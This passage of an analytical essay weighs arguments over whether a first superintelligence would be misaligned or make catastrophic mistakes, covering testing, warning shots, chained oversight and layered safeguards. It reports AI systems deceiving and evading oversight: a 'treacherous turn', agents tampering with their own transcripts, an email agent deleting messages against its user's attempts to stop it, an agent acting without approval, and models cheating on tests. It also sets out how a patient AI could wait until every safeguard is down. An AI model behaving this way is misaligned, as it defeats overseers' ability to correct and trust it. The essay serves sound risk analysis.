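None of this requires capability to grow quickly. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a review by Clara Collier in *Asterisk* magazine, points out that the book's disaster scenario involves AIs that can't improve themselves much. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would settle for a system that could carry out one world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

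He also thinks the problem is solvable. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months, because the methods that work are probably simple. His analogy is the activation function, the rule by which each unit in a neural network turns its input into an output. For decades most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that work badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually adopted a much better rule, the trivial formula max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Even if alignment has a similarly simple solution, the problem would be fatal if people had no chance to find it by trial and error.

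Developers might try to make up for the lack of a test by tricking an AI into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could actually take over, and that a fake weapon differs from one the AI has built and understands in detail. These are good reasons not to rely on an AI passing such a test, though a failure would still be informative.

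Another approach is to study the AI's internal workings, predict how it would reason if it really could take over, and recreate that state in the laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for this in principle. But the prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and the critical try would be the first real test of that theory. Having several superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time.

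The argument shows that some part of the transition has to go ahead untested, but not how likely that part is to fail. New bridges hardly ever collapse in their first rush hour, even though nobody has tested them with those particular cars. To conclude that the untested part would probably be fatal, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that alignment carries over unusually badly from tested conditions to untested ones.

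### Why good behaviour might not last

One possible reason is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the "treacherous turn". A misaligned AI that understands its situation will expect its developers to retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaves while it is weak. So it cooperates, more convincingly as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

A made-up example shows how this affects testing. Suppose developers think a new model has a 60% chance of being aligned, a 30% chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and patient. Aligned models and patient misaligned models pass every test, while careless ones pass half. After ten passes, the chance that the model is aligned has risen to about 86%. But the chance that it is misaligned and patient has also risen, from 10% to about 14%, and a thousand more passes would not lower it.

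Perfect patience is a lot to expect from a system that still makes mistakes at everything else. If a model had a 1% chance of giving itself away on each of 500 occasions, it would get through all 500 undetected less than 1% of the time. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 tried to tamper with their own transcripts, but people found out anyway.

However, a system may have nothing to hide until late. *Contra Collier on IABIED* suggests that AIs that clearly can't take over might not think about doing so, because thinking about it wouldn't get them anything they want. The first model to scheme seriously could then be the first one able to succeed, so there would be no earlier lie to catch. The essay treats this as a possibility that nobody can currently confirm or rule out, which seems right.

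The "sharp left turn", a scenario Soares described in 2022, doesn't need deception either. He worries that once an AI can reason well in general, its abilities will extend to new situations much further than its good aims do. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will find that its experiments fail, and if it learns to reason better, that will help it in every other field too. But an AI with slightly wrong aims can pursue them very successfully, so experience gives it no reason to change them.

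Human evolution is the usual evidence for this. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but humans still invented contraception. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, argues that most people still want children, usually their own. It also cites research in which models trained to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in programming and in other languages.

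In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison with evolution altogether. Natural selection can change only genes, which don't store what a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing, which often predicts people's values well. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

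Upbringing is an awkward comparison for optimists, because many people with ordinary childhoods have done terrible things when they had the power. S.K., a commenter on the essay, argues that if AIs did have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more careful case for optimism in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He argues that if a mix of strange drives already produces fairly good behaviour in today's AIs, an equally strange mix might produce behaviour at least as good in stronger systems. This makes a safe outcome plausible, but leaves open whether the pattern would hold in the first system that could win.

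### How much people could learn beforehand

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can learn from failures before it. Researchers can reproduce some alignment failures in weak models, compare remedies and see which ones keep working as models improve. He thought the lack of a second chance was a bigger problem for institutions than for science, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it goes ahead.

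Yudkowsky's defenders accept that earlier work can help. *Contra Collier on IABIED* compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers would know a lot from earlier space missions, but they would have time for only one attempt to deflect it. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and the important question is how closely practice can resemble the real attempt.

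*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Newton's mechanics as an example. The theory made very accurate predictions for centuries, with only small anomalies such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Anyone who used it to send a spacecraft at close to the speed of light would fail, because relativity becomes important at those speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a regulator who has to forbid the launch because of Mercury's orbit, despite extensive evidence that the theory works.

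At 1% of the speed of light, an object's true momentum is only 0.005% greater than Newton's formula predicts. The gap grows to 0.5% at 10% of light speed and 15% at 50%, and at 90% the true momentum is 2.3 times the prediction. Engineers who jumped straight from 1% to 90% would get almost no warning, but they would discover the problem in time if they tried 10% and then 50% first. So the example supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if there are no useful intermediate tests, or if a misaligned AI, unlike a spacecraft, can conceal its faults during them.

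Barnett and colleagues expect plenty of tests between the point when AIs are easy to switch off and the point when they could easily take over the world. They use Microsoft as an example of something in this middle range, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't easily take over the world either. They think AIs will pass through a similar range, in which they can resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and that people will be able to spot problems and correct them. They argue that this has already worked, because OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing faults and patching them.

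Their essay appeared in November 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in provides some support for both sides. Years of patching had not stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking another company, but the failure was visible and survivable, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. S.K. points to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company also improves its models step by step. One of them becomes misaligned without anyone noticing, because people can no longer read its reasoning, and its successor is worse. The story isn't evidence, but it shows that gradual progress helps only if people can see the faults at each stage.

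*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the central problem as making an AI reject opportunities to go rogue when nobody can safely test whether it will. Evaluators may misjudge what the AI does, training may fail to produce good behaviour even in tests, and developers may lack the data they need. The AI may also be working against them, and its thinking is hard to inspect. Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful about learning from AIs' behaviour, because researchers can run experiments on a very large scale, with other AIs doing much of the work.

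### Passing trust along a chain

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* tries to avoid a big untested leap by splitting it into small ones. Developers would first build an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, where people can still check the results. They would then ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. No system would have to align one vastly more capable than itself.

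Weaker systems could supervise a stronger one. For example, many 12-month agents could together grade a single 24-month agent. They could also test it on problems whose answers they know and keep hidden from it, such as forecasting questions from historical data. The essay expresses hope for a "basin of instruction following", in which a partly aligned AI builds a successor that is better aligned than itself.

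The chain's safety depends on whether errors shrink or grow along it. If each of 20 handovers had a 99% chance of preserving alignment and nobody could correct a mistake, the whole chain would hold about 82% of the time. A small flaw need not be fatal if later generations can correct it. If each generation removes a tenth of the flaw it inherits, only 12% of the original flaw remains after 20 generations. If each generation instead makes the flaw a tenth worse, it grows to nearly seven times its original size.

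Commenters on the essay objected that it assumes the hardest part, an AI that people can already trust to do alignment research. One noted that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, and that cheating in code is much easier to catch than a subtly bad argument about safety. Another recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, and human graders rewarded it because they couldn't tell the difference. An AI could similarly learn to produce alignment plans that merely look convincing.

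This objection is strong, and the essay partly concedes it by accepting that AIs might already be scheming by the time they can do hard research. But the chain changes what has to work on the first attempt. Developers would need a trustworthy researcher of roughly human ability, which they can test in many of the conditions where they plan to use it. That is much easier to achieve than a trustworthy superintelligence, provided that the later handovers shrink the errors.

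### Can anyone test the theory?

Barnett and colleagues' most general complaint is that the theory fits every observation. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour by models as evidence of alien drives, but think good behaviour shows very little because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues write that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They also argue that the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, are recognisably human.

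S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so the theory doesn't predict that any of them would try. Other defenders add that if one theory predicts that AIs will behave well until they can win and then attack, and another predicts that they will always behave well, no observation made before AIs can win will favour either theory.

That answer is fair, but if good behaviour can't count against the theory, it is hard to see what would justify near certainty that the theory is true. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with anything from a 10% to a 90% chance of an AI takeover. That range seems more defensible than the certainty of the book's title. The difference may not matter much for policy because, as S.K. observes, even a 20% chance of genocide would be a good reason not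 to build the system.

Parts of the theory can be tested now. If Soares is right, then as models become more capable, alignment methods should work less well in unfamiliar situations, while the models' abilities still carry over. If Bostrom is right, models that understand their situation should sometimes behave worse when they think nobody is watching. Such tests can't settle what a superintelligence would do, but consistently good results across many generations of models would be hard to reconcile with the book's confidence.

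### Would there be a warning shot?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates Yudkowsky and Bostrom with the assumption that there won't be one, and argues that this assumption looks weaker than it used to. Developers keep changing their models, and a model can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so an early attempt to escape or seize power might well be clumsy.

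A simple model shows when a misaligned AI would act early. Let p be its chance of succeeding if it tries now, W the value it places on success, and V the value it expects from waiting. If failure is worth nothing to it, trying now is better when

pW > V

Suppose W is 100. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different aims may put V at 5, so it tries once its chance of success passes 5%, and it will probably fail. An AI that expects its successors to share its aims may put V at 90 and wait until its chance of success passes 90%. Overconfidence also makes early attempts more likely, because the first systems to try will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances.

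Relying on failed attempts is dangerous. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 14 independent attempts is more likely than not to succeed. The argument from gradual progress has the same problem, because a long middle period might replace one critical try with a series of smaller gambles, and people would have to survive all of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn the right lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an obvious disaster would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligence wouldn't leave time for a rescue. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a bioweapon, its developers could say that the model was too stupid to spot the trick and that a smarter one would solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how little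 changed after COVID-19. The mere possibility that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak might have persuaded governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but such research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025.

According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an effective warning has to be likely to happen, come early enough, and be sudden, shocking and unexpected. People also have to blame AI for it and so want to restrain AI development, and someone needs to have a suitable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. Better military drones would probably make governments want more of them.

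Attacks on infrastructure might do better, because they disrupt everyday life. A ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages and panic buying across the south-eastern United States, and the White House stepped in. A more sophisticated cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but it got little attention outside the security community because power returned within hours. But in both cases the natural response is better cyber defence, and AI companies already present their models as a way to provide it.

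*Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that a warning that leads to effective action may never come. The paper was written by people who want an immediate halt to frontier development, so they have a reason to discourage waiting, but their examples are reasonable. The Hugging Face break-in fits the paper's conclusion. AI was plainly responsible, but most people's lives didn't change, and a company could easily conclude that it only needed to isolate its tests better. Wang's warning in November 2026 followed a mathematical proof, which suggests that an impressive success can alarm people at least as much as a failure.

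### What engineers have got right the first time

Defenders of the book compare aligning a superintelligence with launching a space probe that nobody can repair in flight, or with building a nuclear reactor that must work perfectly the first time. Real first attempts have a mixed record. NASA's first probe to Venus, Mariner 1, veered off course in 1962, and a safety officer destroyed it about five minutes after launch. Its twin, Mariner 2, reached Venus later that year. The James Webb Space Telescope, which is too far away for a repair crew to reach, unfolded successfully on its only attempt in January 2022.

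The first nuclear reactor also worked the first time. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by adding layers of graphite and uranium, measuring the neutrons as the pile grew and calculating the layer at which the chain reaction would sustain itself. They approached the dangerous threshold from below, and they knew from theory which quantity to measure. Alignment researchers have no equivalent method, and finding one would answer Yudkowsky better than more evidence that chatbots are friendly.

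A few famous cases don't establish a success rate for first attempts, and neither does the Apollo programme. In 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that 15 of the 16 missions after Apollo 1 worked, and that six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so. These figures show how well engineers can do after a disaster that they survive and understand.

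NASA traced the probable cause of the Apollo 1 fire to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developers can't trace the fault in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. That is a fair criticism of how little companies learn from each failure. But the comparison understates the difficulty with AI, because an AI, unlike wiring, could behave better during testing in order to be deployed.

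### Ten requirements or three safeguards?

Much of this dispute comes down to how the chances combine. Suppose that a safe outcome has ten requirements. The training has to reward the right behaviour, the AI's aims have to survive a large increase in ability, the tests have to catch deception, nobody can steal the model, and so on. If each requirement holds with 95% probability and they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

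0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The Webb telescope shows how demanding such a list can be. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, any one of which could have ruined the mission. If each had been 99% reliable, the telescope would have had about a 3% chance of working. For a 90% chance, each would have had to be about 99.97% reliable.

Now suppose that developers have three safeguards, such as training, monitoring and restrictions on what the AI can access, and that any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe. If each works with 80% probability and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

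1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Each safeguard is much less reliable than each requirement, yet together the safeguards give a far better result. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly picture something like the list of requirements, while critics who trust in gradual correction tend to picture layers of protection. The layered picture fits a system that is still too weak to win, because people can recover if one layer fails. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, which might get past every layer in the same way.

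The second calculation quickly becomes inaccurate if the safeguards share a cause of failure. Suppose each safeguard still fails 20% of the time, but some of those failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. For example, the developers might have misunderstood how the AI reasons and built every safeguard on that mistake.

| Chance of a failure that defeats all three | Chance that at least one safeguard works |
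|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 97.4% |
| 5% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

If there is a 5% chance of a failure that defeats every safeguard at once, even a hundred safeguards can't raise the chance of success above 95%. Sometimes a safeguard causes the failure. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered control rods whose graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction.

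A patient adversary can do similar damage even when the safeguards fail independently. If each of the three is down on a random fifth of days, all three are down together on 0.8% of days. If an accident happened on a random day, at least one safeguard would nearly always be working. But an AI planning a treacherous turn could wait for a day when all three were down. If it could tell when that happened, it would have a 91% chance of getting such a day within 300 days.

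Correlation can also help. If the ten requirements all depend on one thing, such as whether the AI really wants to follow instructions, they may hold or fail together, and the chance that all hold rises from 60% towards 95%. The hope for a basin of instruction following rests on a similar idea, that an AI that is good enough at the start will help correct the remaining problems.

A real transition would probably have several requirements. If there were ten, each protected by three independent safeguards that worked 80% of the time, all ten requirements would be met 92% of the time. If each set of three also had a 5% chance of failing together, with each safeguard still working 80% of the time overall, the figure would drop to 58%. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would barely raise it, so developers would gain more from finding out what their existing safeguards have in common.

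## Listing the mistakes a well-meaning superintelligence could make

Even if developers solve alignment, so that the first superintelligence wants what people want, it could still be wrong about how to get it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a planet where people argue violently about which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A perfect AI traffic controller would send cars to the safer side, but a real one that cared just as much about preventing accidents could choose the wrong side and kill thousands of people.

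An AI can understand exactly what people want and still get the physics wrong, which is different from misunderstanding an instruction. Yudkowsky also mentioned the sceptics' story of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis and turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it. He answered that everyone who hears the story can tell this would be wrong, so an AI that fully understood human judgement could tell too.

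### Skill comes from practice

The general argument for expecting mistakes begins with the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. A surgeon who has read every textbook still has to learn to operate. A superintelligence is important because of what it can do, so the relevant knowledge is know-how.

People acquire know-how by practising, and practice includes failure, because anyone who never fails is only repeating what they can already do. Becoming more capable doesn't change this, since there are always harder tasks. A superintelligence might find today's hardest problems easy, but people would then ask it to do things that nobody has ever done. It couldn't learn those from books, because most written knowledge comes from somebody trying something and recording what happened, and nobody has tried these things yet.

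This argument is right that failures won't disappear, but it doesn't show how many there would be. Through schools and books, people can learn from others' failures instead of repeating them. Existing data may also be enough to answer many questions that no human has got round to. An AI that could think about a plan for the equivalent of a thousand years might succeed on the first attempt where human engineers would need a dozen.

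Simulation could reduce the number further. A simulation of a cell built up from atoms has few adjustable numbers, because every carbon atom follows the same rules, so a modest amount of data might be enough to get it right. The AI could then fit simpler models to the results and work upwards from cells to people and from people to societies. But exact simulation quickly becomes impossible. Describing 300 quantum particles with two states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The AI would have to use approximations and judge which ones were safe. It also couldn't predict a smarter superintelligence by simulating it in full, because running the simulation would amount to building that superintelligence.

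Sceptics sometimes point out that Andrew Wiles was vastly better at mathematics than a chimpanzee, even though his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake. This is a good reason to think a fallible AI could still outwit people. The example is less reassuring about accidents, because Wiles's mistake harmed nobody during the year or so he needed to repair it. A similar mistake in a plan to alter the atmosphere might cause harm before anyone could repair it.

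### The incompetence gap

The incompetence gap is the distance between the tasks an AI attempts and those it can do reliably every time. A simple model shows how wide it can be. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal error in every hour of a task, and let H be the length of task that it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/H)

| Reliability required | Longest task if H is 40 hours | Longest task if H is 4,000 hours |
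|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 58 hours |
| 99.99% | 21 seconds | 35 minutes |

A more capable AI is more reliable at any given task. But if people give each AI the longest tasks it has an even chance of completing, the more capable one still fails half the time, and at much bigger tasks. Real errors don't arrive at a constant rate, and an AI that catches its own mistakes would do better on long tasks than a constant-rate model predicts. Even so, this problem goes away only if people stop giving the AI harder work as it improves.

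People have good reasons to use an AI for tasks it can't yet do reliably. If a disease kills everyone who catches it, an AI with a 70% chance of designing a cure is worth using. A company that waits for 99.99% reliability will lose customers to one that accepts 99%. Each success also makes a slightly harder task look reasonable, and people often learn that a task was too hard only when the AI fails. An AI that attempted only what it could do reliably would get no practice at anything harder.

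*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay on how badly people might handle the transition, describes a small example from 2026. The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an OpenClaw agent, an AI assistant that can act on a user's accounts, to her real email. It started deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. In another case at Meta, an internal agent posted inaccurate advice without approval. An employee followed the advice, and for a time staff could see sensitive data they had no permission to view.

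The email case shows that even a specialist in AI safety will give an agent more responsibility than it can handle, so it is hard to believe that ordinary users will be more careful. It is weak evidence of how often agents fail, because the essay collects embarrassing incidents to support its thesis and leaves out the days when nothing went wrong. It also doesn't show that a far more capable system would make the same kind of error. The damage was limited to one mailbox, and its owner could still stop the agent.

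### Dangerous experiments

A superintelligence that wanted to cure diseases or find new sources of energy would have to do experiments, some in conditions that have never existed on Earth. It would need to work out in advance whether any of them could cause a catastrophe. Physicists faced this problem in the 1940s, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the planet.

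Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in the calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Further work suggested that the reaction would die out, and the first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater, the air cools and the fire goes out. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value.

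The losses always exceeded the gains, but sometimes only by a small margin. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's finding that the ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to such temperatures, and a further effect would have drained energy from a large fireball. The three physicists still called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out the danger much more thoroughly. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take both a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with 20 times its actual concentration of deuterium (heavy hydrogen).

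Experts can sometimes rule out a catastrophe by theory alone, but Los Alamos, which had produced the 1946 report, made a serious error eight years later. Its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 to 7 megatons, and it yielded 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to a model that left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The designers made this omission even though they understood the relevant theory.

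An error of that size would have exceeded the smallest margin in the 1946 report, although the two calculations concerned different physics and the 1946 one was deliberately pessimistic. A superintelligence would do the arithmetic better than Teller's group, but it might still omit a relevant reaction, because a list of known processes doesn't show what is missing from it.

Ord and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

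P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The real risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If an AI ran a thousand such experiments, each with its own independent report, the total risk would be about one in a thousand, while the reports' own figures would add up to only one in a million.

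An AI might make flawed arguments much less often than people do. Ord and colleagues estimate the human rate partly from retractions of biomedical papers. If every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers might be retracted. If the AI's rate were one in a million, the risk per experiment in the example would fall to about two in a billion, but people would need some way of knowing that the AI was that reliable.

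### Confidence at the edge of its ability

An AI usually has plenty of evidence about how well it does familiar tasks and little about new ones. If it assumes it will do equally well at both, it will be overconfident about the new tasks, where it is most likely to make mistakes.

Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose an AI estimates the value of 1,000 equally good plans, with some random error in each estimate. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 3.2 standard errors better than it is. With a million plans, the gap is about 4.9 standard errors. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. A more powerful planner's choices can fall further short of its estimates, because it considers more plans and is more likely to pick one it has greatly overestimated. An AI that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for this by trusting extreme estimates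 less, but in unfamiliar situations it may not know their size.

A superhuman Go program turned out to have a serious blind spot. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat any professional. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while playing elsewhere to draw its moves away, and it didn't respond to the threat until too late. Another computer program had found this tactic by searching for weaknesses.

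The Go program's defeats show that a system can be superhuman on average and still be incompetent in some situations, even in a field where it has had enormous practice. But the program couldn't reflect on its defeats, whereas a general superintelligence would probably notice that it kept losing. Somebody also had to look for the program's weakness, and an AI without enemies might rarely meet the situation that exposes its own. Still, rare situations do occur eventually. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries with a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with extremely long lists. A superintelligence would regularly work at scales where nobody had tested its methods.

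### Accepting a small risk for a large gain

Skiers know they might die, and most would rather take that risk than stay at home. An aligned AI might similarly accept a small risk of human extinction in return for something people want very much. This would be a mistake if the AI underestimated the danger or misjudged how much risk people would accept. If everyone concerned would agree to the risk, taking it is more of a gamble than a mistake.

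Repetition can make each gamble look reasonable and the whole series disastrous. Suppose an AI can take actions that each have a 99% chance of making the future 5% better and a 1% chance of ending it. Each raises the expected value of the future by about 4%, because

0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04

An AI that maximises expected value would take the gamble every time. After 100 gambles, the future would have a 37% chance of existing, and it would be about 130 times better if it did. Its expected value would be nearly 50 times higher, but most people would regard the policy as insane. An AI could follow it without ill will if its developers had taught it to add up benefits in this way and had never considered a long series of gambles.

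The history of the atomic bomb shows how little agreement there is about acceptable risk. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. When Kent asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably considered a risk of about that size the limit of what was acceptable.

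Compton's limit isn't obviously unreasonable if one counts only people alive at the time. A three-in-a-million chance of killing a world population of about 2.3 billion is an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, and the Second World War was killing more than 20,000 people a day. But extinction also prevents every future generation from existing. Kent calculates that, even ignoring the value of future lives, consistency with ordinary radiation safety policy would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, around a billion times stricter than Compton's limit. An AI that tried to respect "human" attitudes to risk would have to choose a limit somewhere within that range.

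Physicists also misjudged what their own numbers meant when they assessed a particle collider at Brookhaven in 1999. One group calculated that ten years of operation had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of destroying the Earth, and added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow. Over that period, the same limit would allow about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Another group described a limit of roughly one in ten thousand as a comfortable margin, and withdrew the remark after Kent objected. These experts didn't want to endanger anyone, but they were better at physics than at deciding how much danger was acceptable, and the same could be true of a superintelligence.

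### Errors in building a successor

An AI with good aims would normally try to keep them. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can see what the pill would do. An AI that improves itself or designs its successor should likewise reject any change that would damage its aims, if it can predict what the change will do.

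That condition may be hard to meet. An AI that tries a tactic in the outside world and fails can update its beliefs and try again, but a mistake in changing its own code may damage the part that would have detected it. If the AI makes a million changes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its aims, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them does.

OpenAI had a minor accident of this type in 2019, while training a language model to produce text that human raters liked. A programmer's change to the code accidentally reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever the raters liked least. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* recounts that the model therefore responded to every prompt with the most explicit text it could write. The team was asleep and noticed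 only after training had finished.

A small mistake by well-meaning people was enough to make training optimize for the opposite of what they wanted. The training process itself worked well, and a more powerful one would have reached the wrong goal faster. But the accident isn't evidence that such errors last long, because anyone who read a few lines of output could see that something was wrong, and an automated researcher would not have needed to sleep during the run. A flaw that changed only a few decisions in ten thousand would be harder to find, and a successor could inherit it.

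An AI's aims could also change gradually, without any single identifiable error. An AI's values can be modeled as a direction. If each generation approves a successor whose values point two degrees away from its own, and every change goes the same way, then after 45 generations the values are at right angles to the original ones and have nothing in common with them. If the changes go in random directions among a great many possible ones, the total change is only about 13 degrees. The size of the change therefore depends on whether something keeps pushing the values the same way. Competition might do this if slightly less scrupulous systems finish their work sooner and developers keep choosing the fastest.

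Comparing each successor with the first generation, not just with its immediate parent, would catch this kind of drift. But the first generation might not understand its distant successors well enough to judge them. Some of the changes might also be improvements. Few people would want a powerful AI to enforce the moral opinions of 1826 forever, and later generations may feel the same about the opinions of 2026. An AI that locked in its present values to prevent drift would make a permanent commitment when it had the least experience.

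### Binding commitments made too early

Such commitments are tempting when several powerful agents compete. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve, so the first to commit wins. If both throw away their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

In 2019 Kokotajlo pointed out that AIs could get into what he called commitment races. An AI might be able to commit itself far more firmly than a person can, for example by rewriting its own decision procedure and letting a rival inspect the result. It would want to do this before its rival did. It might even avoid finding out what the rival was doing, because in a game of chicken, a driver who sees that the other car has no steering wheel has to swerve. Each AI therefore has an incentive to commit before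 it has thought carefully about the consequences.

Some made-up payoffs show the danger. Suppose that winning is worth 1 point and a crash costs each side 100. Each AI commits at a random moment during the same day, and each needs an hour to notice and verify the other's commitment. The chance that they commit within an hour of each other is

1 − (23/24)² ≈ 8%

An 8% chance of losing 100 points is an expected loss of about 8 points, far more than the one point at stake. The race could also lead both AIs to act in the first hour, which would make a crash almost certain.

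To protect its country from blackmail, a well-meaning AI might promise devastating retaliation against any threat, and then meet a rival that had already promised never to back down. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. It kept the system secret, even though a commitment can deter only an opponent who knows about it. Perimeter is evidence that governments make such commitments, but not that they usually end badly, since no disaster followed.

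Wiser agents might escape the race. They could promise to accept whatever bargain a neutral and better-informed adviser would recommend, or make promises that lapse unless renewed. But an AI that stays flexible can be exploited by one that doesn't. How serious this problem is depends on how many AIs are similarly strong, since a single dominant AI has no rival to race against. If there are several, developers could prohibit binding commitments until the systems have more experience. This would have little downside if every developer did it, but could put a developer that did it alone at a serious disadvantage.

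### Philosophical errors acted on at scale

Mistakes in philosophy can last for centuries, because a false view of consciousness or of what makes a life worth living doesn't fail visibly, as a badly designed bridge does. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, has long argued that this makes philosophy a special danger in the transition to superintelligence. AI may help philosophy much less than fields with easily checked answers, because even experts can't say exactly how they recognise philosophical progress. If so, people and AIs would have immense power but no better idea than before of how to use it.

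A mistake about which things are conscious could be catastrophic. Suppose an AI becomes convinced that a computer copy of a person's brain has all the experiences of the original. It offers everyone a longer and happier life as a copy, and everyone accepts. This might be the best thing that has ever happened if the theory is right, but if it is wrong, nobody is left to experience anything. The copies would behave exactly like the originals and say they were happy, so no later observation would reveal the mistake.

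Doctors have made a related error. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on many newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. They meant well, but the babies couldn't tell anyone that the theory was wrong. Researchers later measured the babies' stress responses and showed that those who received proper anaesthesia did better. The case supports Dai's worry that well-meaning experts can act on a bad theory of consciousness for a long time. It also shows that evidence can sometimes correct such a theory, as long as the people affected still exist and someone investigates.

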